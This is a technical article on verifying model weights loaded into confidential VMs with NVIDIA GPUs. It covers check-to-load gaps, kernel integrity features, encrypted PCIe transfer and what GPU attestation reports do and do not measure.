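llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers as well as servers, has long memory-mapped its weight files by default, with options to switch this off or to lock the pages in memory. It can check tensors for invalid numbers while loading, which would catch some corruption but not a substituted model with valid numbers. Its developers also supply a tool that computes digests of a file and of each tensor in it, but the tool is a separate program, so its result applies to its own read of the file. llama.cpp can also leave part of a model on the processor.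 That part can stay mapped for as long as the model runs, which means the kernel may drop and reread some of its pages weeks after the check.

NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage can move data from a disk to GPU memory without passing through main memory. Gan and Ghodsi point out that hashing on a CPU doesn't fit this path, because it requires the weights to be in main memory. An operator can hash the file first and then load it directly, but the direct load reads the weights from storage again, however large the page cache is. Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's system, avoids this problem by hashing the weights after they arrive on the GPU. GPUDirect Storage also has a compatibility mode that uses ordinary file reads through main memory, and Gan and Ghodsi used this mode in their experiments. An operator who has turned the feature on therefore still has to find out which path the data takes.

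### What signing tools cover

Signing tools don't close the window. According to its package description, *model-signing 1.1.1* validates the signature and compares fresh hashes of the files with the signed list. It then finishes, and another program loads the files.

IBM's instructions for its Granite models follow this pattern. They ask users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified files in their local copy, and then to run the verification command on it. This suits someone who has just downloaded a model to a laptop that nobody else uses. On a server with shared storage, the files may change between verification and the next restart.

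In a post on its security blog, Google (2025) recommends checking a model before any use and at every step, including when someone uploads it to a public repository, selects it for an application or uses it in further training. More frequent checks catch more changes, but if the loader rereads the file after the last check, the file can still change between that check and the reread.

The signing tools also rely on users to make sure the check happens. *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, gives this as the reason for a new component for Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs, called containers, across many machines. The component automatically verifies signed models before programs use them. According to Red Hat, it does so by adding init containers, which run before the main program starts. This keeps operators from forgetting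 the check, but the checker is still a separate program that finishes before the loader begins, like the one that reports a match at 7:02 in the timeline above.

Making the storage read-only for the main program doesn't solve this either, because another machine with write access, or the host that supplies the disk, could still change the file.

### Ways to close the window

The remedies differ mainly in whose changes they catch.

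| Remedy | Changes it catches or prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the private buffer that goes to the GPU | Any change to the file, including by the host | Changes to the loader's own memory |
| Check each tensor during loading | The same, if the loader hashes a private copy | The same, and missing or exchanged tensors if the list is incomplete |
| Log files changed while measured | Writes through the VM's own kernel | Changes by the host or another machine |
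| Verify every read in the kernel | Changes to the disk, including by the host | Changes after the data reaches memory |

**Hashing the private buffer** is the most direct remedy, and the TDX system for private adapters described earlier uses it. The loader reads each shard once into memory that no other process shares, then builds the tensors from the copy it hashed, so later changes to the file don't affect the weights. It can process one shard at a time, so it needs a buffer of about 5 GB rather than 140 GB. It should check each shard's hash before parsing the header, because attackers can use bugs in the parsing code to get into a confidential VM. The VM must also have no unprotected swap space on the host's disk, because the kernel could move the buffer there and read it back later.

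Verification takes more hashing and memory when a model runs on several GPUs. Each of the eight GPUs needs only 17.5 GB of weights, and with memory mapping its process can skip most of each file. But checking the digest of a whole file requires reading the whole file. If each of the eight processes verified the files on its own, they would hash 1,120 GB in total to load 140 GB. With one shard in memory per process, the buffers would take about 37 GB, more than half the memory of a 64 GB VM. An engine can avoid this by having one process read and verify each shard and pass the slices to the others, but the operator then has to trust that handover.

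An operator who can't modify the loader can instead give it sealed in-memory copies of the files. Linux can keep a file entirely in memory and seal it, after which the kernel refuses any further writes. The checker copies a shard into such a file, seals it, hashes it, and gives the loader the sealed copy to open. Sealing comes before hashing so that the copy can't change after it is hashed. The drawback is the memory these copies use. If the loader expects all 30 files at the start, they take up 140 GB on top of what the loader itself uses.

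Locking pages is a weaker alternative. A program can map a shard, lock it in memory, and then hash it and copy the tensors from the mapping. On a local disk, the kernel will not drop the locked pages, so it does not request the data from the host again. Another process in the VM can still change what the program sees by writing to the file. According to the Linux manual, the mapping flag for locking may also leave some pages unread without reporting an error. The manual recommends a separate call, mlock, for programs that can't accept this.

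Per-tensor checks reduce how much data a loader must hold and hash at a time. The publisher provides a digest for each tensor, and the loader checks each tensor as it arrives, so a process can skip the tensors it doesn't need. The list has to tie each digest to the tensor's name, shape and number type. Otherwise someone could swap two layers of the same shape, and every digest would still appear in the list. If a GPU needs only some rows of a matrix, the loader still has to hash the whole matrix unless the publisher also provides digests for smaller blocks.

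These checks are easy to get wrong with memory mapping. If a loader hashes a mapped tensor and then copies it to the GPU, it reads the tensor twice, perhaps a second apart. If the kernel has dropped the pages in between, the host can return different data on the second read. To prevent this, the loader has to copy the tensor into private memory first, hash that copy, and send the same copy to the GPU.

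Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes the files that a policy selects when programs open them, and adds the digests to a list. It also logs signs that a digest may not match what the program read. According to the description of a Linux kernel change, the kernel records an "open-writers" violation if a program opens a file for reading while another has it open for writing. If a program opens a file for writing while another has it open for reading, the kernel records a time-of-measure to time-of-use violation. Repeated violations could fill the list, so a later version of IMA limits how many the kernel records each time a program opens a file for reading.

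IMA can alert an operator that an update overwrote a shard during loading, but it doesn't stop the overwrite or the load, so someone has to read IMA's list and act on it. According to a comment in the Linux kernel source, violations apply only to measured files, so a policy that leaves out the weights gives no warning about them. A more serious limit is that the kernel notices these violations only when a program on the same machine opens the file. When the host changes the data behind a virtual disk, or another machine changes a file on shared storage, no program in the VM opens the file to make the change, so the kernel has nothing to record. IMA is therefore useful against mistakes and ordinary programs inside the VM, but it gives no protection against an untrusted host, which is the central case.

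**Verifying every read in the kernel** protects against a malicious host. The Linux feature dm-verity divides a read-only disk volume into blocks, typically of 4 KB, and stores their digests in a tree whose single top digest, the root hash, covers all of them. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page explains that the kernel checks each block when it reads it from the disk, and fails the read if the block doesn't match. If the kernel drops a page from memory and reads it again, it therefore checks it again. Two settings weaken this protection. One makes the kernel log corrupted blocks and deliver them anyway. The other makes it check each data block only the first time, which detects changes made while the system was off but not changes made between reads while it runs. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in confidential VMs, uses dm-verity for model weights because a malicious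 host could alter the disk after a signature check. By its own measurements, the tree adds about 0.8% to storage, or 1.1 GB for the 140 GB model, and loading from a fast disk with an empty page cache takes about 80% longer. At that rate, the 70-second load in the example would take about 126 seconds. Unmodified loaders can use such a volume, including through memory mapping, but the protection depends on the root hash, because anyone who can choose the root hash can choose the weights.

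## Encrypted transfer from a confidential VM to the GPU

If an operator ensures that the weights can't change between being checked and being loaded, the confidential VM has the right bytes in its private memory. The weights must then cross PCIe to the GPU, and encryption is meant to protect them from the host during the transfer. That encryption supports the third of the five premises, that the transfer delivered the loader's result to GPU memory.

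NVIDIA doesn't publish a full specification, so much of the public detail comes from Gu and colleagues. They instrumented the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver and observed a single H100 in a confidential VM, using driver versions 550 and 570. They had to infer what happens inside the GPU from NVIDIA's patents and the messages the driver exchanged with the GPU.

### The session between driver and GPU

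When the confidential VM starts, the NVIDIA driver inside it opens a session with firmware on the GPU using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side sends the other a public value and combines the value it receives with its own secret. Both arrive at the same shared secret, which the host can't compute even though it carried both messages. The exchange alone doesn't show that the other party is a GPU, so the driver also needs attestation to verify the GPU's identity.

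Gu and colleagues found that the VM and the GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret. The copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory, use 32 of them. The H100 has eight logical copy engines for secure transfers, and each has four keys, one per direction for the driver and one per direction for ordinary programs. Because each direction has its own key, the host can't take data that the GPU sent and return it to the GPU as if it came from the VM. The other 12 keys protect messages to and from two small processors on the GPU, one that manages it and one that handles security tasks.

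Programs use the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU computing. The CUDA library requests the keys meant for ordinary programs from the driver, so both the driver and the process that loads the weights have a key that can protect the weights in transit.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces encryption keys automatically when they have been in use too long. However, release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) exclude key replacement for Blackwell GPUs and for the eight-GPU Hopper mode that the running example needs. In that Hopper mode, an operator can get new keys only by restarting the VM, which requires loading all 140 GB again.

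### From private memory to GPU memory

Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, break a copy to the GPU into five steps. For a piece of a weight tensor, they are:

1. The loader prepares the piece in the VM's private memory.
2. Software on the processor encrypts it with AES-GCM, an authenticated encryption method, which also produces a short tag for checking integrity.
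3. The software copies the encrypted piece to the bounce buffer.
4. The GPU's copy engine reads the piece from the bounce buffer across PCIe.
5. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the piece and writes the plaintext to protected GPU memory.

The bounce buffer is ordinary memory that the VM has made accessible to the host. The host can read, overwrite or delete what is in it, and can see how much data passes through.

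The GPU keeps most of its memory in a protected region. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives 90% as an example, or 72 GB of an 80 GB GPU. A firewall stops the host from reading or writing the region over PCIe. Once the GPU's compute units have accessed the protected region, any attempt they make to read memory outside it causes a fault. The host therefore can't make kernels read their weights from shared memory, although the kernels could still read a different copy inside the protected region.

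To test how much of the GPU the host can still see, Gu and colleagues read its entire 16 MB block of control registers from the host, 4 bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 1,042 of the roughly 4.2 million locations returned other values, and the rest returned error codes. The researchers couldn't determine what those 1,042 registers do and asked NVIDIA to explain why they need to stay accessible.

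### What the experiments found on each path

Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU. Each has its own keys and its own code, so a finding about one doesn't carry over to the rest.

| Traffic | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Driver calls to the GPU's control processor | Intercepted the calls, decoded them with a list of 1,588 command types, and inspected the shared memory from the host | Contents encrypted; queue positions and headers in plaintext |
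| Small copies by the driver | Timed 4,394 copies of 8 to 4,096 bytes | Contents encrypted; timing reveals when a copy is large |
| Reports of memory faults | Caused faults on purpose with a test program | Reports encrypted; the host can see when a new one arrives |
| Unified virtual memory, which moves pages between processor and GPU | Instrumented the drivers and reconstructed the sequence of commands | Main command channels protected; the queue and completion signals of the channel that sets them up are not |
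| Commands to erase freed GPU memory | Traced the driver's signing function | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA, including model weights | Intercepted the library's calls to its encryption functions | Keys identified; protection of the data not established |

The first finding has the clearest consequence for integrity, because the host can change the pointers that mark which driver call comes next, even though it can't forge a call. Gu and colleagues infer from what they saw in shared memory that this might reorder, repeat or omit calls, and they recommend encrypting the pointers too. For unified virtual memory, they think signatures on the individual commands would probably stop the host from running altered ones.

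The last row of the table matters most for weights, but Gu and colleagues marked both secrecy and integrity there as unknown because CUDA's runtime and the part of the driver that moves its data are closed source. They present the encrypted route through a copy engine as "reasoned speculation". In their conference slides, they conclude more confidently that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

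Other evidence supports the encrypted route. NVIDIA describes it in its white paper, and the CUDA library fetches the copy engines' keys. Yang and colleagues measured transfers at up to 3.03 GB per second, slightly below the 3.36 GB per second at which one processor core could run AES-GCM, as one would expect if a single core encrypts every byte. But none of this tests whether the GPU rejects a weight transfer that the host has altered, so that claim still depends on NVIDIA's description of its own product.

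The path can also depend on how the loader allocates memory. Loaders often put data in pinned memory, which the operating system can't move or discard, because GPUs normally read it faster. Yang and colleagues found that this advantage disappears in confidential mode, apparently because CUDA handles pinned memory through the unified virtual memory system. If so, some weights take a path whose driver is open source.

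### What the authentication tag proves

AES-GCM combines encryption with an integrity check. The sender uses the session key K, a message number n and the data P to produce the encrypted data C and a tag T. The GPU receives C′ and T′, which the host may have changed. It computes the tag that C′ should have under K and its own message count n, and accepts the message only if the result equals T′. Without K, the host cannot feasibly produce a valid tag for altered data, so if the GPU accepts the message, C′ = C and the decrypted data is P.

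Encryption alone wouldn't protect the weights from tampering, so the GPU also checks the tag and rejects altered data. AES-GCM encrypts by combining each bit of the data with a secret bit, so flipping one bit of the ciphertext C flips the same bit of the plaintext P. Without the tag check, if the host flipped the sign bit of a weight in the bounce buffer, the GPU would decrypt 0.5 as −0.5 and every other weight correctly. The effect of such a change is predictable, especially when the host knows the data, as it does for a published model, although Nertney and Mandakolathur write that altering encrypted traffic is highly unlikely to have a predictable result.

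The message number stops the host from replaying old data. Suppose the operator replaces the model with a newer version while the VM keeps running, and the host has saved the encrypted copy of the older version. If the host puts that copy back in the bounce buffer, the GPU checks it against the current message number instead of the one the sender used, so the tags don't match and the transfer fails.

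A successful check therefore proves that the GPU received what the holder of the session key sent, in order and unaltered. Three details limit this statement:

- The order holds within one channel, since each channel keeps its own count. Two shards sent over different channels can arrive in either order.
- The tag covers the data. A separate command tells the copy engine where in GPU memory to write it, and that command needs its own protection.
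- The tag covers messages that arrive. If the host withholds the last one, the loader finds out only from the signal that reports a finished transfer, so this signal needs protection as well.

The proof is also useful only to the GPU. Unlike with a digital signature, the VM and the GPU hold the same key, so an outside auditor couldn't tell which of them produced a recorded message and its tag.

### Correctly encrypted wrong weights

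The tag check doesn't compare the weights with a reference value for the model, so it can't detect changes made before encryption. For example, someone inside the VM could change the first row of the earlier 4×4 matrix from 127, −64, 10, 32 to 127, −64, 10, 0 before the CUDA library encrypts it. The library would encrypt the altered row with the correct key and the next message number, and compute a valid tag. The GPU would repeat the calculation, find that the tags match and store the altered row.

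| What happens | Tag check on the GPU | Weights on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| The loader sends the developer's weights | Passes | The developer's |
| The host alters one bit in the bounce buffer | Fails | The altered piece doesn't load |
| The host resends an earlier piece | Fails | The old piece doesn't load |
| The loader reads last month's checkpoint by mistake | Passes | Last month's |
| The provider sends an 8-bit substitute | Passes | The substitute |
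| The host swaps a file that nobody checks | Passes | The swapped file's |

In the last row, the host alters the weights in storage, which encryption would prevent it from doing on PCIe. Encrypted transfer protects the weights only once they are encrypted, so it can't make up for an unverified file.

Attaching a label to each message wouldn't let the GPU detect substituted weights, because whoever substitutes the weights would also choose the label. AES-GCM lets the sender include extra data that the tag also covers, such as a model name or digest, but the GPU could confirm only that the sender attached it. To detect the substitution, the GPU would have to compute a digest of what it received and compare it with a reference value from a source that the sender doesn't control.

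### The software trusted before encryption

All software that handles the weights before encryption, or has access to the key, has to be trustworthy. This includes:

- the VM's operating system kernel, which can read and write all of the VM's private memory;
- the NVIDIA driver, which negotiates the shared secret and gives out keys;
- the CUDA libraries, which request the keys and encrypt the data;
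- the encryption library that CUDA calls, which in the H100 experiments was OpenSSL;
- the inference engine and the libraries it loads, such as PyTorch, which build the tensors.

In their CUDA experiment, Gu and colleagues made the CUDA library load a modified copy of OpenSSL, which let them intercept every encryption call the library made. They only observed the calls, but a modified copy receives the data in plaintext and could replace it before encryption. An administrator inside the VM can install such a copy without breaking the encryption or touching the GPU.

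An administrator also has simpler options, such as replacing a weight file and the reference value stored beside it, pointing the engine at a different model, turning on quantization, or overwriting tensors in the engine's memory before the copy. In each case the GPU receives valid messages from the legitimate key holder. The administrator can also send more messages after loading, since the session stays open as long as the VM runs.

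The VM checks some of this software as it starts. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how its kernel checks the signatures of drivers that request direct access to the hardware, which makes it harder to replace the NVIDIA driver unnoticed. The libraries and applications that run above the drivers need a separate check. A relying party outside the VM needs evidence about the drivers, libraries and applications, and particularly about the loading program, because the session key doesn't show whether the CUDA library has been modified.

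### Which kinds of transfer are available

An ordinary server leaves the weights open to the host throughout, and the confidential configurations differ in which connections they protect.

| Configuration | Protection between VM and GPU | Protection between GPUs | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hopper GPU per VM | AES-GCM through a bounce buffer | Not needed | Available |
| Eight Hopper GPUs in one VM | AES-GCM through a bounce buffer | None | Available |
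| One Blackwell GPU per VM | AES-GCM through a bounce buffer | Not needed | Available |
| Several Blackwell GPUs in one VM | AES-GCM through a bounce buffer | Encrypted | Available on B200 and B300 |
| Direct encrypted device link | Encryption in the PCIe hardware | Depends on the GPU | Not in NVIDIA's 590 driver |
| Storage directly to the GPU | None | Not applicable | Incompatible with confidential mode |

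In August 2025, NVIDIA supported one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM, either a B200 or an RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. Unlike the GPUs described earlier, which keep plaintext in memory, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. NVIDIA later added support for several Blackwell GPUs per VM. Its Confidential Containers architecture is a tested combination of hardware and software for running containers in confidential VMs. The architecture's *Release Notes* list multi-GPU support for the B200 in version 1.0.0 and add the B300 in version 1.1.0. In a blog post, NVIDIA says the B200 and B300 both support up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink.

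**Links between GPUs** matter when one GPU receives weights for others. If the first of the eight GPUs receives all 140 GB in pieces and passes on seven eighths of them, 122.5 GB cross NVLink after the tag check. Hopper does not encrypt this traffic. Gu and colleagues attribute this to performance, and note that someone able to intercept the traffic at the switches or links could alter it. Protecting it would require a key for each pair of GPUs. An operator with Hopper GPUs can avoid this exposure by having the VM send each GPU its portion directly.

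Blackwell has hardware for encrypting NVLink, but the feature took time to reach users. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found no NVLink in a confidential VM with eight GPUs, and later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver.

**Direct encrypted device links** would remove the bounce buffer. Once the VM has verified the GPU, the processor lets the GPU read the VM's private memory, and hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic and checks its integrity. The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support this. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its SEV-TIO. A single mechanism would cover all PCIe traffic, so NVIDIA would no longer have to protect six kinds of traffic separately.

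Nertney and Mandakolathur list direct links as an alternative for Blackwell in one part of the white paper and as a future option in another. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver list support only for bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication only in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more planned for later versions. The Confidential Containers release notes don't mention direct links, even for version 1.1.0. An operator should therefore assume that weights pass through a bounce buffer unless the notes for their own driver say otherwise.

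A direct link wouldn't help with the wrong weights in the earlier example, because the GPU would fetch whatever was in private memory, including the altered row.

**Reads from storage directly to the GPU** don't fit this design because they bypass the VM that encrypts the data. NVIDIA's release notes list GPUDirect RDMA, which lets other devices access GPU memory directly, as incompatible with confidential mode. The notes don't mention GPUDirect Storage, but a direct read from disk needs the same kind of access to a region that the firewall blocks. This restriction makes verification easier because all weights pass through the VM's private memory, where the loader can hash the exact buffer it passes to the CUDA library.

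### What the transfer costs

Yang and colleagues published measurements in 2025 from an H100 NVL with 94 GB of memory, an Intel Xeon 6530 processor at 2.1 GHz, CUDA 12.4 and driver version 550. The GPU ran in a developer version of confidential mode, which keeps the encryption but allows performance measurements. At their peak rate of 3.03 GB per second, sending 140 GB would take an estimated 46 seconds, though they didn't load a model of that size. Encryption accounts for most of that time, because one core running AES-GCM at 3.36 GB per second would need 42 seconds to encrypt the same data.

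If eight processes each encrypted 17.5 GB on their own core at the peak rate, the transfer would take under 6 seconds. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and memory bandwidth or other shared resources could make it slower. The added time also depends on how the loader schedules its work. Reading the files at 2 GB per second took 70 seconds in the earlier timeline, so a loader that encrypts one piece while it reads the next could avoid adding most of the 46 seconds to the load time.

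In the benchmark programs, copy operations took on average 5.8 times as long in confidential mode as outside it, with a range of 1.17 to 19.69 times. These programs differ a lot from a model loader, so the average is a poor guide to how much longer a 140 GB load would take.

Published weights don't need secrecy, so in principle the VM could skip the encryption and keep only the integrity check. Yang and colleagues measured up to 8.9 GB per second for GHASH, the function behind the integrity check in AES-GCM. At that speed, one core would process the 140 GB in about 16 seconds. NVIDIA's design encrypts bulk data whether or not it is secret, so operators of open models spend processing time on encryption they may not need.

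Confidential mode mostly slows loading. Once data was on the GPU, compute kernels ran only 0.48% slower on average. But kernels in programs that relied on unified virtual memory ran 189 times slower on average, because pages kept crossing PCIe in encrypted form. An inference engine that keeps its weights in unified virtual memory might send the same weights to the GPU many times, and each time the GPU would receive whatever the VM's memory held at that moment.

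## What a GPU attestation report measures

Encrypted transfer delivers the weights to whichever device holds the session keys, so the confidential VM also needs evidence that this device is a genuine GPU in a safe configuration. The GPU provides this evidence in a signed attestation report. NVIDIA's reports cover the device, its firmware and its settings, but not the weights, even though the chip that signs the report also holds them. Two GPUs running different models can therefore return the same measurements.

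### The fields of the report

NVIDIA's GPUs produce the report through SPDM, the protocol that also sets up the session keys. The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (version 1.4.0, 2025), from DMTF, the industry association that maintains the protocol, defines the exchange. A checker sends a request containing a random 32-byte nonce and can ask for one measurement or all of them. The device returns the measurements with a signature over the exchange. A given GPU may use an earlier version of the protocol, but the H100 report that Gu and colleagues describe has the same main parts.

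| Part | Contents | What a checker learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 32 bytes from the checker | The GPU signed after the checker chose the nonce |
| Measurement records | 64 records, each with a digest | Whether firmware, fuses and settings match expected values |
| Opaque data | Identifiers of the driver and VBIOS versions | Which reference values apply |
| Signature | Made with the GPU's attestation key | The key's holder signed exactly this content |
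| Certificate chain, sent separately | Five certificates | Whether NVIDIA vouches for the key |

The VBIOS is the firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU board. If every digest is 48 bytes long, each measurement record takes 55 bytes in DMTF's format, and all 64 records take 3,520 bytes.

The report's signature covers the nonce, so an operator can't answer a new request with an old report. This protects only whoever chose the nonce. Intel (2026) documents a GPU-only option in Intel Trust Authority, its attestation service, in which the client software generates the nonce. A remote user who later sees the result therefore can't tell from the nonce whether the GPU signed the report before or after the user's request.

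The certificate chain links the attestation key to NVIDIA. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU measures certain hardware fuses as it starts and derives the attestation key from the results. A second key, fixed in the chip at manufacture, signs the certificate for the attestation key. NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs the certificate for the fixed key, and two more certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root. One of these is called the "model certificate", but it is unrelated to AI models. The checker discards the root certificate that the driver supplied and uses its own copy, since a compromised driver could otherwise supply a whole false chain. It also checks with NVIDIA's servers whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

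### Comparing measurements with NVIDIA's reference values

NVIDIA publishes the reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, one for each driver version and one for each VBIOS version. The IETF wiki page *nvidia endorsement distribution api* shows how anyone can list the available files, which also cover network adapters and the NVSwitch chips that connect GPUs.

clauverjat (2024), in *Output of nvtrust/guest_tools/attestation_sdk/tests/SmallCombinedTest.py*, posted a log of NVIDIA's own software checking one GPU with driver 550.90.07. The software worked in this order:

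1. It read the driver and VBIOS versions from the driver.
2. It validated the GPU's certificates and checked that none had been revoked.
3. It compared the nonce and both versions with those in the report, and verified the report's signature.
4. It fetched the two reference files and verified their format, certificates and signatures.
5. It compared the measurements with the reference values and accepted the GPU.

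Let mᵢ be the measurement at index i, and Rᵢ the set of values that the reference files allow there. The comparison succeeds only if mᵢ is in Rᵢ for every index that the files mark as active. The software also rejects the files if both mark the same index as active, since it would be unclear which value to expect.

A mismatch can occur without tampering. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels by programming fuses during diagnostics. This changes the measurements, and drivers before version 550.127.05 don't accept the new values, so a repaired GPU can fail attestation with an older driver. The measurements can change when the GPU's memory hardware changes, but they don't change with the memory's contents.

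The reference files label their entries with generic names such as Measurement_1, so an outsider can't tell from them which component each digest covers. NVIDIA is more open about some other products. Its *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, which covers a network adapter, lists what each index means. Two indices hold firmware hashes, another holds a hash of the hardware configuration, and another shows whether anyone has used a debugging token since the last reset. A similar table for the H100 would let outsiders verify what its 64 records cover.

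### What the token asserts

An operator can verify the report locally or send it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token with the results. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything that the current version of the token can contain: six claims about the result as a whole and 31 about each GPU. The claims for each GPU cover:

- its hardware model and a unique device number;
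- the driver and VBIOS versions;
- the state of each certificate chain and reference file;
- whether the nonce, signature and measurements passed;
- whether secure boot is on and debugging is off.

The token's claim about measurements is only "success" or "fail". The token doesn't include the measurements, so someone who receives only the token can't repeat the comparison and has to trust NVIDIA to have done it correctly. NVIDIA also makes the GPU and publishes the reference values, so an error or a compromise at one company could affect the GPU, the reference values and the comparison.

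A checker has to infer the confidential mode, partly from the measurements, because none of the claims is a simple flag for it. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a measurement mismatch can mean that the GPU is in the developer version of confidential mode. The guide advises restarting in production mode and replacing the system if the mismatch persists.

A passing result also doesn't mean that the firmware is current. The list on the IETF page includes driver 535.104.05, from an older series than the 550 driver in the log. NVIDIA can withdraw a version by revoking the certificate behind its reference file. Until it does, a relying party that wants a newer version has to check the version claims and set its own minimum. It should also check the token's separate warning field, which carries a message if NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold.

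### What the "driver" measurements contain

In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that verification against the reference files still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel driver in the VM. The user had assumed that attestation checks this driver, as the name "driver reference file" suggests.

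According to the reply in the thread, the GPU's internal processors run firmware from both the board's flash memory and files that the kernel driver loads onto the GPU. The GPU measures both, along with its fuses, and signs the results. The "driver" measurements therefore cover firmware that the driver loads, and "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly."

Gu and colleagues found that part of the GPU's firmware comes as a binary archive inside the driver's source code, and another part is a file that the driver installs in a system directory. Each driver release therefore has its own firmware, which explains why NVIDIA organises the reference values by driver version. A modified driver that loads the original firmware leaves the firmware measurements unchanged. It also passes the version check if it still reports the original version number.

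The GPU's report therefore wouldn't reveal that someone had modified the driver to alter the weights before encryption. The user in the thread concluded that evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU's side of attestation, perhaps with IMA or dm-verity.

### Two GPUs, two models, matching measurements

In *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, another forum user asked whether a report can identify the process, container or model running on the GPU at a given time. None of the 37 claims NVIDIA lists for its tokens identifies a process, container, model or set of weights.

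Suppose a provider has two identical servers, each with eight H100s on the same driver and VBIOS. One runs the developer's 70-billion-parameter model, and the other runs the 8-bit substitute. A user who requests a report from one GPU on each server can get the same 64 measurements, driver and VBIOS versions, and "success" result from both. The nonces, device numbers and signatures differ, but they would also differ if both servers ran the same model. If the provider replaced the model on one server and the user requested another report from the same GPU, only the nonce and signature would need to change.

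The first attestation report normally cannot cover the weights, because the GPU does not hold them yet. According to Gu and colleagues, the user switches the GPU to a "ready" state only after the report passes all checks. The engine loads the 140 GB of weights after that.

Requesting another report after loading the weights doesn't help, because it covers the same components. The new nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the signed measurements may be older, because DMTF allows a device to return measurements it took earlier. If the device can't take new ones on request, the checker has to reset it to get them, and resetting a GPU would mean loading the weights again.

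Attestation on Blackwell GPUs doesn't appear to cover loaded data either. Intel's documentation, dated June 2026, includes a sample token for Blackwell GPUs with driver 590.48.01. The token has the same kinds of claims as NVIDIA's list, and none of them covers loaded data. NVIDIA's description of one claim is out of date, because it says the GPU must be from the Ampere or Hopper generation, but the sample shows that check passing on Blackwell.

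### Whether SPDM could carry a digest of the weights

SPDM allows a device to report on its weights. None of the eleven measurement types in DMTF's specification is specifically for data that a user loads, but some are general enough to hold a digest of it.

| Type of measurement | Could it hold a digest of resident weights? |
|---|---|
| Read-only code, or changeable firmware | No, weights are neither |
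| Hardware or firmware configuration | Not in the ordinary sense |
| Debug and device mode | No, the format is fixed |
| Firmware version, or firmware security version | No |
| Hash-extend measurement | Yes, it can cover any sequence of data |
| Manifest, free-form or structured | Yes, the manufacturer or a standards body defines the content |
| Informational | Only as a note, since this type isn't for security |

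The protocol also lets a device use any index from 1 to 239 for any measurement, and an H100 report has 64 records. The weights themselves would not fit, because a response can hold at most about 16.8 MB of measurements and each GPU in the running example holds 17.5 GB of weights. But a single free-form manifest could hold 1,365 digests of 48 bytes, far more than the 30 needed for one per weight file.

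A hash-extend measurement combines many pieces of data into one value. It starts as m₀, a string of zeros, and each new item changes it:

mₖ = H(mₖ₋₁ ‖ dₖ)

Here H is the hash function, dₖ is the next item, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. If the GPU extended the value with a digest of each of the 30 files as the data arrived, m₃₀ would depend on all the files and their order, so loading shard 2 before shard 1 would give a different result for the same weights. A checker would need a fixed loading order or a log of what the device added, and SPDM has a request for such a log.

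To measure loaded weights, GPU firmware would have to compute their digests, and someone would have to supply reference values. NVIDIA can publish values for its firmware, but it can't know the digest of a customer's private model, or of the rearranged and quantized version that a particular inference engine produces. Several proposed designs add measurements of tensors. SPDM lets each manufacturer choose what to measure, so anyone checking an accelerator from AMD, Intel or Google has to consult that company's list of measurements to see whether its reports cover loaded data.

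A signed report can contain a digest that the GPU did not measure. The requester chooses the nonce, so a provider could use the SHA-256 digest of the developer's published model, which is 32 bytes long, the same length as the nonce. A genuine GPU would sign a report containing that digest even if it had never held the model. Readers therefore have to check which field a digest is in and who supplied it.

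### Joint attestation of the processor and the GPUs

A relying party needs reports from both the GPU and the CPU, because the GPU's report doesn't cover the software in the VM and the CPU's doesn't cover the GPU. Intel calls GPU-only attestation incomplete and recommends a combined procedure for confidential VMs that use its TDX feature. Software in the VM collects a CPU report and a report from each GPU, then sends them to Intel Trust Authority in one request, which can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel's service checks the CPU report and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's service, which returns a token. Intel then checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's token and includes that token in its own.

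Intel issues a token only if both its own service and NVIDIA's are online. A local verifier can replace the call to NVIDIA's service, but it still needs reference files and certificate status from NVIDIA.

The combined token also contains a single true-or-false result for the GPUs, which Intel recommends as the main thing to check. This result covers only the GPUs in the request. If a provider submits seven reports for a server that uses eight GPUs, the result can still be "true", so the relying party should count the device entries. The NVSwitch chips matter too, because traffic between Hopper GPUs crosses them unencrypted. Google Cloud's format for NVIDIA evidence includes these chips and has separate modes for one GPU, several GPUs and protected PCIe.

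Two valid reports in one token don't prove that the VM uses the GPUs in those reports. Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be on a different server from the VM, as long as the GPU's driver runs on the GPU's own server. Suppose a provider runs the VM on server A, whose GPUs are not in confidential mode, but submits reports from confidential GPUs on server B. Every report is genuine, and each GPU has signed the verifier's current nonce. If the verifier checks the reports separately, it accepts them all, even though the weights are in GPU memory that the host can read and alter.

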